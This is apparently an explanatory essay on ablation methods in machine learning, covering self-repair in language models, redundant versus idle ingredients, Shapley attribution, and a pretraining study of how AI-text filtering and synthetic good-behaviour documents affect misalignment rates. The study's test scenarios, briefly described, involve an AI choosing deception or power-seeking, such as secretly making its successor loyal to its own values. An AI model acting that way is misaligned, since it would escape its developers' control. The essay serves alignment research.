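McGrath and colleagues measured how a 7-billion-parameter model compensates when one layer is ablated, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with the output it produced on unrelated prompts. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and the contribution of layer 20 grew. Across the middle layers, later parts restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

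Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could teach it to work without them. But the model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

Some of the 70% came from weakened opposition rather than from a replacement. Late MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers, often lower the score of the token the model predicts. When an ablation removes support for that token, these layers lower its score less. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a score, which causes a late part to subtract 0.7. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation followed the direct effect most closely, almost all of the response came from weakened opposition.

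Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by switching off single attention heads in several models. They found it in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Repair was usually partial, though sometimes the score ended up higher than before the head was switched off.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of this compensation to normalization, which rescales the network's combined signal to a standard size on every input. Removing a head tends to shrink that signal, so normalization enlarges what remains as a by-product. If a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10, and removing it makes the other 9.5 grow by 2%, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The researchers estimated that normalization offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but they advise treating the figure as a rough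 guide.

They also found that the "backup" heads copy names in general text even when nothing is switched off. One possible explanation is preemption, in which several heads can do the job and the first to do it removes the signal that would have prompted the others. But Rushing and Nanda present this as a hypothesis, and some kinds of head don't seem to have such substitutes.

### Whether anything switches on

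Switching a part off gives only two measurements, one before and one after. They can't show whether a later part started compensating only after the removal or had been responding in proportion to its input all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) addresses this by varying the size of the intervention.

The researchers gave four language models pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false, and asked for a verdict on each. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values between their normal activation and their activation on the opposite statement. They called the position on this scale the dose, $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they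 carry the opposite signal.

A backup that switches on after a loss should stay flat until the signal has weakened enough, and then rise. Most later units followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is how much unit $r$ supports the correct verdict, $\text{own}_r$ is its support when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. If $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-3$, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the core signal is gone. In a before-and-after comparison, the unit would seem to be a backup that switched on after the removal, even though it follows the same rule in both cases.

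Of the 81 units the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, whose support rose as the core signal weakened, and the other 16 moved in the same direction as the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test on the name task also followed the rule, all as counterweights.

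This is strong evidence against a sudden switch in the units tested, although another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. The tests covered one kind of verdict at one position in the text, plus the name task. The researchers also chose units with an obvious link to words about truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the rest of the network. The counterweights still compensate, in the sense that the removal changes their contribution and this makes up some of the loss, but they don't need a special mechanism for detecting damage.

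The dose also helps explain why different ablation methods disagree. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. A researcher who wants to delete the information should set the activation to 5, the midpoint. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, five times as strong as the false statement's signal.

An ablation can therefore exaggerate a part's importance, as well as hide it when other parts compensate. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the misleading input "spoofing" and tries to minimize it by choosing the constant replacement value that does the least damage. On the name task, this reduced the typical component's measured importance to 11% of what it was when the component was set to zero. A large measured effect may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of replacement value.

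### Mueller's argument about missed causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes redundancy as a general problem for research that ablates one component at a time. Mueller imagines two neurons that feed a third. Either can bring the third close to its maximum, so removing one makes little difference, and a search through single components could miss both. Developers can often prune a network or train a smaller copy without losing much performance, which Mueller takes as a sign that redundancy is common.

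Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and states that simple ablation would find the preempting component but miss its backup. This can't be true in general, because by Mueller's own description the backup produces the output once the first component is gone. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the first component doesn't change the output, and a researcher who measures only the output finds neither component.

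Ablation can still reveal a component when compensation is incomplete. If removing a component has a direct effect of −1 and a backup restores 70% of the loss, the output falls by 0.3. A researcher would then detect the component with a cutoff of 0.2 but not with one of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair seldom changes which components are identified as important, because a few matter far more than the rest. So ablation often finds the preempting component, but only because real backups tend to be imperfect. Measuring the direct effect would be safer, since a backup can't hide it.

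Mueller proposes finding backups by ablating the components already discovered and then searching again. If the first search found nothing, there is nothing to ablate, so the researcher has to try combinations of components. Mueller also recommends activating normally inactive components to see whether they can produce the behaviour, much as an add-one-in test does for ingredients.

The claim that researchers "systematically" miss redundant causes goes further than the paper's evidence. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components' effects usually add together, so each has a measurable share. The results for the eleven heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* are consistent with this. Their separate effects added up to about half of their joint effect, so single ablations understated their importance but did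 not reduce it to zero.

### What changes when training runs again

None of these network experiments retrained a model, so the claims below about recipe ablations are inferences from how training works. Retraining leaves much more room for compensation, because the weights can change and the researcher can adjust the settings.

Suppose a base model has a misalignment rate of 40%. Safety conversations reduce it to 10%, and a preference round then reduces it to 5%. Without the conversations, the preference round reduces the rate from 40% to 6%. The leave-one-out effect of the conversations is 1 point, although they reduced the rate by 30 points in the full recipe.

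The preference round compensated for most of the loss, but the amount of compensation depends on what one would have expected the round to do. If it had removed 5 points again, the final failure rate would have been 35%. If it had halved the rate again, the final rate would have been 20%. The 6% outcome is lower than both, so the round must have worked differently on the new starting model. A 20% outcome would have been harder to classify, because the round would have removed more failures than before, but only by applying the same proportional reduction to a larger number.

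Some backups don't change when another part is removed. A system prompt that prevents the same failures with or without the safety conversations is redundant but doesn't compensate for their removal. A lucky random seed isn't compensation either, because the removal didn't cause it.

The retrained model may also reach the same score in a different way. Without conversations that explain why a request is harmful, it might learn from the preference round to refuse whenever certain words appear. This would compensate for the missing conversations on the original test, but the model could still fail on harmful requests that avoid those words. Researchers could check for this by testing both models on unfamiliar cases.

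Researchers can compensate for a removal themselves. For example, a developer might drop the KL penalty and find that the model's answers get worse, then restore their quality by lowering the learning rate and stopping the RL stage earlier. These gentler settings keep the model close to its starting point, as the penalty did, so the penalty looks unnecessary in the final table.

Compensation can also come from the data mixture. If two safety datasets each make up 5% of the training data, and the developer removes one but keeps the total share of safety data at 10%, the other's share doubles. Replacing the removed dataset with neutral filler would avoid this.

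An ablation with fixed settings estimates what the ingredient contributes to this particular recipe, while one with retuned settings estimates how well a developer could manage without it. The second estimate is more useful for deciding what to drop, provided that the full recipe received the same amount of tuning. The ingredient will look less important than it is if the developer tunes only the reduced recipe, and it may look more important than it is if the settings were chosen for the full recipe and never revisited.

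A report could show both kinds of compensation with fairly simple additions. For retuning, it could list every setting changed after the removal and give the scores before and after those changes. This can require much more compute, since trying four settings for each row of a five-row ablation table takes 20 training runs instead of five.

Compensation by later stages is easier to detect, because the researcher needs only saved copies of the models and some extra testing. The researcher tests the models trained with and without the ingredient at the point where it would have had its first effect, and again after each later stage. In the example above, the gap between the two models would be 30 points before the preference round and 1 point after it, and the final scores alone would show only the 1-point gap.

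## A pretraining experiment that tested ingredients alone and together

Tice and colleagues pretrained one model with each of two ingredients alone, one with both and one with neither. This set includes models that most ablation tables leave out, so the results show the effect of adding each ingredient by itself as well as the effect of removing it from the pair. One ingredient lowered the misalignment rate by 13.8 points when used alone, but removing it from the pair raised the rate by only 5.0 points.

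### The two ingredients and the test

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One ingredient is a filter that removes text about AI. It drops any document that contains a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that mentions an intelligent machine together with a word such as "manipulates" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than miss something, so the filter also caught plenty of neutral writing about machine learning.

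The other ingredient is a large set of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well. Language models wrote them in formats such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In each one, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned action, and the text explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test scenarios present similar choices. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Of the 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 draw on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 draw on a textbook. The researchers generated documents only for the article scenarios, about 2,800 for each, so the textbook scenarios test whether the documents' effect carries over to scenarios they were not written for.

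An earlier draft by Tice and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the two ingredients. Its only model with the documents also had the filter, so the reported fall from 41% to 4% was the effect of both together. The later paper adds a model with the documents but no filter.

### Filtering alone and filtering in the pair

The table gives the paper's misalignment rates for the base models, before any post-training. The comparisons that follow are calculated from the paper's published rates, and the paper does not report most of them.

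| Pretraining recipe | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtering only | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Documents only | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Both | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The gap between filtering's two effects is even wider on the textbook questions than on the article questions. Filtering alone is worth 17.9 points on the textbook questions, but removing it from the pair loses only 1.9. The documents lose a smaller share of their apparent value. They are worth 35.5 points alone and 26.7 in the pair on article questions, and 33.7 and 17.7 on textbook questions.

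An ordinary ablation of the full recipe would show only the smaller figure for each ingredient, its leave-one-out effect. On the textbook questions, these effects add up to 19.6 points, although the two ingredients together lower the rate by 35.6. The add-one-in effects add up to 51.6. On the article questions, the leave-one-out effects add up to 31.7 points and the add-one-in effects to 49.3, while the two ingredients together lower the rate by 40.5. In both cases, the total reduction lies between the two sums, as it must when each ingredient has less effect if the other is already present.

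The ablation would rank the two ingredients correctly, because the documents matter more by every measure, but it would exaggerate the difference. On the textbook questions, the documents have about twice the effect of filtering when each is used alone, and more than nine times the effect when each is removed from the combination. Filtering's Shapley value, which for two ingredients is the average of its effect when used alone and its effect when removed from the combination, is 9.4 points on the article questions and 9.9 on the textbook questions.

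Some of this overlap was unavoidable. If the separate effects added up, the model with both ingredients would have a misalignment rate of −4.6% on article questions and −12.0% on textbook questions. Since a rate can't fall below zero, filtering had to have a smaller measured effect once the documents were added, whether or not the documents did the same thing as filtering.

### Points and log-odds

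To find out whether the documents really take over filtering's work, it helps to use a scale without a floor. For a misalignment rate $p$, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A fall of 0.69 in the log-odds halves the odds of a misaligned choice, whether the model starts at 40% or at 4%. Log-odds also suit a test with two options because, on any single question, they equal the difference between the scores the model gives the two answers. This holds only roughly for rates averaged over thousands of questions.

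On the article questions, filtering lowers the log-odds of failure by 0.59 without the documents and by 0.84 with them. With the documents, filtering has fewer failures left to prevent, but it prevents a larger share of them. On the textbook questions, adding the documents shrinks filtering's effect on the log-odds from 0.86 to 0.41. Filtering then has fewer failures left to prevent and also prevents a smaller share of them. Only the textbook result therefore shows redundancy on both scales.

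If the two ingredients' effects on the log-odds were additive, the model with both would choose the misaligned action in 5.3% of article questions and 2.6% of textbook questions. The measured rates were 4.2% and 4.0%, so the pair did slightly better than expected on the article questions and slightly worse on the textbook questions.

This disagreement between scales is familiar in medicine. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, discuss trials with a yes-or-no outcome in which patients receive one treatment, another, both or neither. They define an interaction in three ways, using differences, ratios and odds ratios, and point out that if there is no interaction on one scale, there is one on another.

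Points are the better scale for a developer who wants to know how many extra failures dropping the filter will cause. Log-odds are better for asking whether the filter still shifts the model's choices as strongly when the documents are present.

Even the textbook result depends on the scale. Filtering improves the model from one failure in every 2.5 cases to one in 4.6 without the documents, and from one in 17 to one in 25 with them. Measured in cases per failure, filtering helps more when the documents are also used. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, and both interactions here are removable. An interaction is not removable if an ingredient helps in one recipe and harms in another. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about a gene that raises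 a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, because the reversal remains on any scale that preserves the order of the outcomes.

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the documents only late in training, which gives a rough check on these results. The documents appeared only in midtraining in one version, and only in an extra stage, the last 1% of base-model training, in another. The table shows how much filtering lowered the misalignment rate in each case, with the reduction in log-odds in brackets.

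| When the model saw the documents | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.8 points (0.59) | 17.9 points (0.86) |
| Throughout training | 5.0 points (0.84) | 1.9 points (0.41) |
| Midtraining only | 3.7 points (1.00) | 3.5 points (1.72) |
| Last 1% only | −1.9 points (−1.15) | −0.9 points (−0.93) |

Measured in percentage points, filtering always has a much smaller effect once the model has seen the documents. The log-odds results are far less consistent. When the documents appear only in midtraining, filtering's effect on the textbook questions doubles in log-odds instead of halving, so only one version of the experiment gives evidence of redundancy on both scales.

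Filtering appears to do harm in the bottom row, and no change of scale could account for that. But the article rates behind that result are only 0.9% and 2.8%, and the second has a standard error of about 1 point across different wordings of the questions. The log-odds comparison for the main models is also fragile, because a small error in points at such low rates is a large error in log-odds, and the gaps between expected and measured rates were only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

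### When removing the filter looks harmless

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. They repeated the test under four system prompts. One contained only instructions for answering, while the others also told the model that it was an AI assistant, a helpful one, or a helpful, honest and harmless one. These are the results on article questions:

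| System prompt | Neither | Filtering only | Documents only | Both | Filtering's effect alone | Filtering's effect in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 34.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 4.1 points | −2.4 points |
| AI assistant | 41.0% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 10.6% | 9.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Helpful | 40.3% | 32.5% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 7.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Helpful, honest and harmless | 33.5% | 27.7% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 5.8 points | 2.0 points |

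When the prompt contains only instructions, removing the filter from the full recipe lowers the rate from 15.6% to 13.2%, so the removal looks harmless or even slightly beneficial. The difference is only a little larger than its standard error of about 2 points. A developer who ran only this ablation would have no reason to keep the filter. Under each of the other prompts, however, removing it raises the rate by 2 to 3 points. The pattern is the same on the textbook questions, where removing the filter from the full recipe appears to help only under the instructions-only prompt.

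The paper concludes that when the documents are available, filtering adds too little benefit to justify its complexity. Dropping the filter in that case is reasonable, particularly since a crude filter also discards useful text. But filtering still helps alignment when a developer doesn't have the documents, lowering the rate by 4 to 10 points after post-training.

Under the two longest prompts, filtering appears to help less when combined with the documents, mostly because there are fewer failures left to prevent. With the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, its effect on the log-odds is 0.27 alone and 0.26 with the documents, so there is no sign that the documents weaken it. But with the "AI assistant" prompt, the effect falls from 0.42 to 0.18, so the case for redundancy depends on the prompt as well as on the scale.

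### Post-training as a partial substitute

Post-training is also an ingredient, and its effect depends on the others. For the model with neither pretraining ingredient, post-training lowers the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 34.9%, with instructions only. For the model with the documents, it raises the rate from 9.2% to 13.2%.

These before-and-after comparisons combine the effects of post-training and a change in prompts. Every prompt for the base models began by stating that the model was an AI, but the instructions-only prompt for the chat models didn't mention AI. The "AI assistant" prompt is a closer match, and with it, post-training lowers the rate by 3.7 points without the documents and raises it by 3.2 points with them. So a large part of the 9.8-point improvement under the instructions-only prompt may come from the change in wording.

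The pattern is more consistent across prompts than the size of the effect. Under all four prompts, the rate is lower after post-training for the model with neither ingredient, but not for the model with the documents. The filtered model's rate barely changes under three of the prompts. A researcher who removed post-training only from the filtered recipe could easily conclude that post-training has no effect on these choices.

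The documents also have less effect after post-training. They lower the rate by 35.5 points in the base model and by 22 to 29 points in the chat models, depending on the prompt, so between 61% and 81% of their original effect remains. Pretraining and post-training therefore look like partial substitutes on this test, because post-training achieves some of what the documents otherwise would.

Substitution can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose after post-training under three of the four prompts. If post-training only taught the model what the documents had already taught it, the rate would have stayed about the same. The rise suggests that post-training also undid part of the documents' effect.

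Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between their safety data, which mostly concerned misuse, and the test scenarios, which involved deception and power-seeking. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on better-matched safety data. General post-training may also weaken the effects of earlier training, regardless of the safety data. Similarly, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that ordinary preference training made small models refuse fewer harmful requests.

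If the mismatch is responsible, the measured overlap depends heavily on this particular post-training. If a developer added preference data about deception and power-seeking, post-training might replace much more of the documents' effect. The same documents would then have a smaller leave-one-out effect.

The score also doesn't measure most of what post-training is for. With the "AI assistant" prompt, the full recipe has a misalignment rate of 10.6%, compared with 4.2% for the same model before post-training. A developer who went by this score alone would skip post-training and end up with a text predictor instead of an assistant.

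### One run for each recipe

Tice and colleagues trained each recipe only once. Their error bars reflect variation between eight ways of presenting the questions, so they don't show how much the rate would change with another random seed. Tice and colleagues estimate that one model costs about $35,000 to train from start to finish, so repeating the four main recipes once would cost around $140,000.

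The misalignment rate of the model with neither ingredient calls for particular caution, because its pretraining checkpoint came from an earlier project and it had the strongest tendency to favour an answer based on its position in the list. An error in that rate would distort both add-one-in effects but neither leave-one-out effect. For filtering to have the same effect alone as in the pair, the true rate would have to be 35.9% instead of 44.7% on article questions, and 23.6% instead of 39.6% on textbook questions. The 8.8-point error on article questions would be about as large as the biggest gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, though on a different test. The 16-point error on textbook questions would be much harder to explain by chance.

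The researchers also trained a model on documents about AIs behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 6.1 points more often than the model without those documents. After post-training, it did so 8.0 points less often, with instructions only. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. However, models that saw such documents only late in training remained worse than the baseline. Repeated runs would help here too, because a single run can't show whether the reversal would happen again.

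The earlier draft also reported that further training on harmless tasks moved some models back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The effect disappeared when the researchers used roughly a hundred times more data and a slightly different mixture. They wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim.

The test is simple, but it distinguishes obviously good answers from bad ones. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. However, picking between two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task with tools, which the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to attempt. The post-training also had no RL stage. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used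 some of the same documents in a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini, and found smaller differences on these questions and no consistent differences in more realistic chat and agent tests.

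## Telling a redundant cause from an idle one

An ingredient whose removal changes nothing may be redundant, meaning something else in the recipe has the same effect, or idle, meaning it makes no difference in any combination. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to drop several such ingredients, because only idle ones are safe to drop together.

The table gives invented misalignment rates for a recipe with three ingredients, A, B and C, under three explanations.

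| Recipe | A and B back each other up, and C is idle | A, B and C are all idle | Any one of A, B and C is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Without A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Without B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Without C | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Without A and B | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Without all three | 40% | 5% | 40% |

An ordinary ablation table would stop after the "Without C" row, and every column is the same up to that point. Removing A and B together raises the rate only if each can make up for the loss of the other and nothing else can make up for the loss of both. If the rate stays at 5%, C may still be making up for the loss of both, and the researcher has to remove all three to find out.

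### What a joint removal proves

Let $R$ be the recipe without A and B. Suppose that each single removal leaves the score unchanged but the joint removal lowers it:

$$v(R\cup\{A,B\})=v(R\cup\{A\})=v(R\cup\{B\})>v(R)$$

Then adding either A or B to $R$ raises the score, so neither ingredient is idle. This conclusion doesn't depend on diminishing returns or anything else about the rest of the recipe, but the joint loss has to be larger than noise could produce. If the single removals also cause small losses, the researcher should compare the joint loss with their sum. If removing each ingredient alone lowers the score by 2 points and removing both lowers it by 4, the results show no sign of overlap.

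A loss after removing a larger group is harder to interpret. If the score falls when a developer drops ten ingredients at once, at least one of them matters, but the other nine could be idle. The developer can then add each ingredient back on its own. An ingredient that restores part of the score is not idle, though this check misses ingredients that work only in pairs.

The researcher mainly needs a good guess about which ingredients to remove together. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) likewise argue that, in teams of language models that pass work to one another, the researcher has to intervene jointly on alternative sources of the same information.

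Removing ingredients together can also reveal a redundancy in something other than safety. Suppose two safety datasets contain the only conversations in the training data. A model trained without either one never learns to hold a conversation, and it does badly on the safety test for that reason alone. The datasets were redundant sources of the chat format rather than of safe conduct. Replacing both with neutral conversations would show whether the model needed them for the format or for safe conduct.

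### Starting from a smaller recipe

Adding one ingredient to a bare recipe shows whether that ingredient can improve alignment by itself. This takes one training run for the bare recipe and one for each ingredient, and the researcher doesn't have to guess which ingredients overlap. A clear gain shows that the ingredient isn't idle. A null result proves much less, because the ingredient may work only with another that the bare recipe lacks. For example, preference data that teach a model to choose the safer of two answers may do little for a base model that can't yet answer questions.

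A less drastic option is to remove only the suspected backup, then repeat the single removals with it left out. For one pair of ingredients, this takes the same training runs as a joint removal. It is more efficient when a researcher suspects that one ingredient compensates for the loss of several others, because the run without that ingredient can be the baseline for testing all of them.

*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for enough combinations of loss terms to show how this works. The researchers used three loss terms to train a system that predicts which AI models will do best on a given dataset. The listwise term scores the whole predicted ranking, the pairwise term scores comparisons between two models, and the pointwise term scores each model's prediction separately. With all three, the predicted rankings had a weighted correlation of 0.745 with the true ones,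 where 1 is perfect.

Removing the pointwise term from the full recipe lowered the correlation by 0.017, to 0.728. This was the smallest loss of the three, and Cai and colleagues infer that the term mainly serves as calibration. But removing it lowered the correlation by 0.054 (from 0.703 to 0.649) when the pairwise term was already missing, and by 0.041 (from 0.632 to 0.591) when the listwise term was. These larger losses suggest that the pointwise term partly overlaps with both of the others. The figures come from single runs. Cai and colleagues found that random seeds made little difference compared with the gaps between rival methods, but 0.017 is much smaller than most of those gaps.

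Removing the suspected backup first fails if the researcher suspects the wrong ingredient, because the real backup is still in place. It can also fail if the removed ingredient was both a backup and a prerequisite for the ingredient being tested. For example, ordinary fine-tuning might teach some safe behaviour and also make a later safety stage possible. Without the fine-tuning, the safety stage would appear useless.

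### Harder tests for models that already exist

As with gene knockouts, a different test may reveal an effect that the first one missed, and an ingredient that does nothing on easy cases may matter on difficult ones.

*Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model criticises its own answer and revises it if it finds a fault. The loop raised accuracy from 26.2% to 40.4% on 500 competition mathematics problems, but only from 73.8% to 74.0% on 500 reasoning puzzles from Big-Bench Hard. A researcher who had tested only the puzzles might have called the loop idle.

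Yu and colleagues conclude that reflection helps most where the model's first answers are unreliable, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The loop raised accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93.6% to 97.8%, removing about two-thirds of the errors, yet it did nothing for the puzzles, which were harder. The kind of task probably matters, so a researcher should vary that too.

If removing an ingredient causes a loss under harder conditions, the ingredient isn't idle, but this doesn't prove it is redundant. Its backup may have failed under the harder conditions, or the ingredient may do a separate job that the original test didn't involve. A test so hard that every model fails can't show whether the ingredient matters.

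Another approach is to corrupt a part instead of removing it, so that other parts have no gap to fill. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on a team of five agents answering medical questions. When they removed each agent in turn and reran the team, the agent that assessed risk accounted for 5% of the total damage. When they instead made each agent in turn introduce serious errors, it accounted for 35%. They attribute such differences to other agents rebuilding the missing content. Part of the increase arises because these figures are shares of a total, and the share of the agent that chose the next step fell from 78% to 32%.

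Corruption has the opposite weakness, because it can make an unimportant part look vital. In another of their experiments, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, but the team's score fell sharply when that agent introduced errors. Similarly, training a model on examples of bad conduct shows how far a training stage can steer the model, but not how much the original examples contributed.

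### A null result that survives joint removal

Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation in which the components look redundant until they are removed together. They described a reward with four components: correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity (weighing different interpretations). They turned each component into an instruction in the prompt of a model with fixed weights, rather than training a model on the reward.

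With all four instructions, the model answered 73% of 100 Big-Bench Hard questions correctly. It scored 75% without the efficiency instruction, 71% without the reflection instruction, and 71% without the diversity instruction. These small differences could mean that the instructions are redundant, but the model still scored 73% when the researchers removed all three and kept only the correctness instruction.

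A separate set of runs removed that last instruction too. Over three runs, the model averaged 73.3% with no instructions and 73.3% with all four. Adding any one of them alone gave between 73.3% and 74.0%. Neither removing all four together nor adding them one at a time revealed an effect, so the study doesn't support redundancy. All four instructions seem to be idle on this test.

They don't prove it, because the sample is small. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points for each score and about 12 for the difference between two independent scores. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since every condition used the same questions. However, the same model scored 81% on those questions in another session, which Yu and colleagues attribute to variation between sessions. The experiment is good evidence against a large joint effect but can't exclude one of a few points.

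Yu and colleagues suggest that the components jointly shape the self-criticism loop, but the evidence for this is also weak. The model scored 73% when its self-criticism followed all four principles and 69% when it only checked for correctness, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Dividing the credit

When a joint removal does reveal a shared effect, a researcher may want to know how much of it to credit to each ingredient. The leave-one-out effect gives two perfect duplicates nothing, and the add-one-in effect gives each of them the whole gain. The Shapley value, which averages what an ingredient adds over every order of adding the ingredients, lies between the two:

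$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of ingredients, and the bracket is what ingredient $i$ adds to the recipe $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the ingredients in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose ingredients A and B are duplicates, and the score is 0 with neither and 100 with either or both. Whichever is added first raises the score by 100 points, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each ingredient adds 50 points.

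For two ingredients that fail independently, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of failures that they let through. The Shapley value of the first is the average of its add-one-in and leave-one-out effects:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-q_1)+(1-q_1)q_2\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q_1)(1+q_2)$$

With $n$ equally strong ingredients, the values must be equal and add up to the total gain, $1-q^n$, so each is $(1-q^n)/n$. The table compares the three measures in points.

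| Ingredients | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Add-one-in effect | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two duplicates | 0 each | 50 each | 100 each | 100 |
| Two that each stop 90% of failures | 9 each | 49.5 each | 90 each | 99 |
| One that stops 90% and one that stops 50% | 45 and 5 | 67.5 and 27.5 | 90 and 50 | 95 |
| Three that each stop 90% | 0.9 each | 33.3 each | 90 each | 99.9 |

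In the third row, the stronger ingredient gets about two and a half times as much credit as the weaker one, while the leave-one-out effects make it look nine times as important.

Recent work shows that leave-one-out fails in the same way outside training recipes. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored each sentence in a document by how much it helped to answer a question. One test asked for the current dose of a painkiller and the name of the person who set it. Two sentences each gave the dose, and two others each gave the name. Leave-one-out scored these four between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as a sentence about hallway lighting. Their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8, while those of the irrelevant sentences were between −0.1 and 0.

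Chen and colleagues built that example to make leave-one-out fail. On ordinary collections of questions, the two methods ranked sentences almost equally well (0.784 against 0.779 on one collection, where 0.5 is chance). The choice of method matters mainly when the material contains near-duplicates. Cai and colleagues found near-duplicates in their own system, which reads both a model's name and its description. Each input helps considerably by itself but adds less when the other is present, and leave-one-out did not reveal this overlap.

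### What a Shapley value leaves out

A positive Shapley value shows that an ingredient isn't idle, but it doesn't show whether the ingredient is redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves this with two identical AI models. Either one alone earns the full score, so each has a Shapley value of one half, even though deleting either one wouldn't lower the score. The paper's alternative measures how much of a model's behaviour no weighted mixture of the other models can reproduce, so an exact copy scores zero.

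Very different recipes can produce the same Shapley values. In each row below, A and B together are worth 100 points.

| Relation between A and B | Score with A alone | Score with B alone | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Separate contributions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

A developer who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell whether dropping A would remove none, half or all of the gain. Reporting the leave-one-out effect as well solves the problem in this example, because a redundant ingredient has a positive Shapley value and a leave-one-out effect near zero, whereas both are zero for an idle one.

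However, an ingredient with a Shapley value of zero isn't necessarily idle. It could add 10 points to the empty recipe and take 10 away from a fuller one, which also averages to zero.

The credit also depends on how the researcher divides up the recipe. Suppose two datasets are duplicates and get 50 points each. If the researcher splits one into two files, and each file is still enough alone, the three duplicates now get 33.3 points each. The unsplit dataset has lost a third of its credit, although the training data are the same.

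### Cutting the number of training runs

Computing an exact Shapley value for $n$ ingredients requires scoring all $2^n$ combinations. For training data, each combination requires a newly trained model, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ten ingredients make 1,024 combinations. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimated, training a model from scratch once for each combination would cost about $36 million.

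The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Chen and colleagues used 50 orders for about ten sentences, and going up to 150 barely improved their rankings. But they were querying a small network that scores a set of sentences almost instantly. For a training recipe with ten ingredients, 50 orders could involve more than 300 different recipes.

The worst-case guarantee is also weak. Chen and colleagues prove an error bound under which 50 orders ensure, with 95% confidence, only that all ten values are within 49 points of the truth on a 100-point scale. Typical errors are much smaller, but guaranteeing that all ten values are within 10 points would take about 1,200 orders, and it would be simpler to train all 1,024 recipes.

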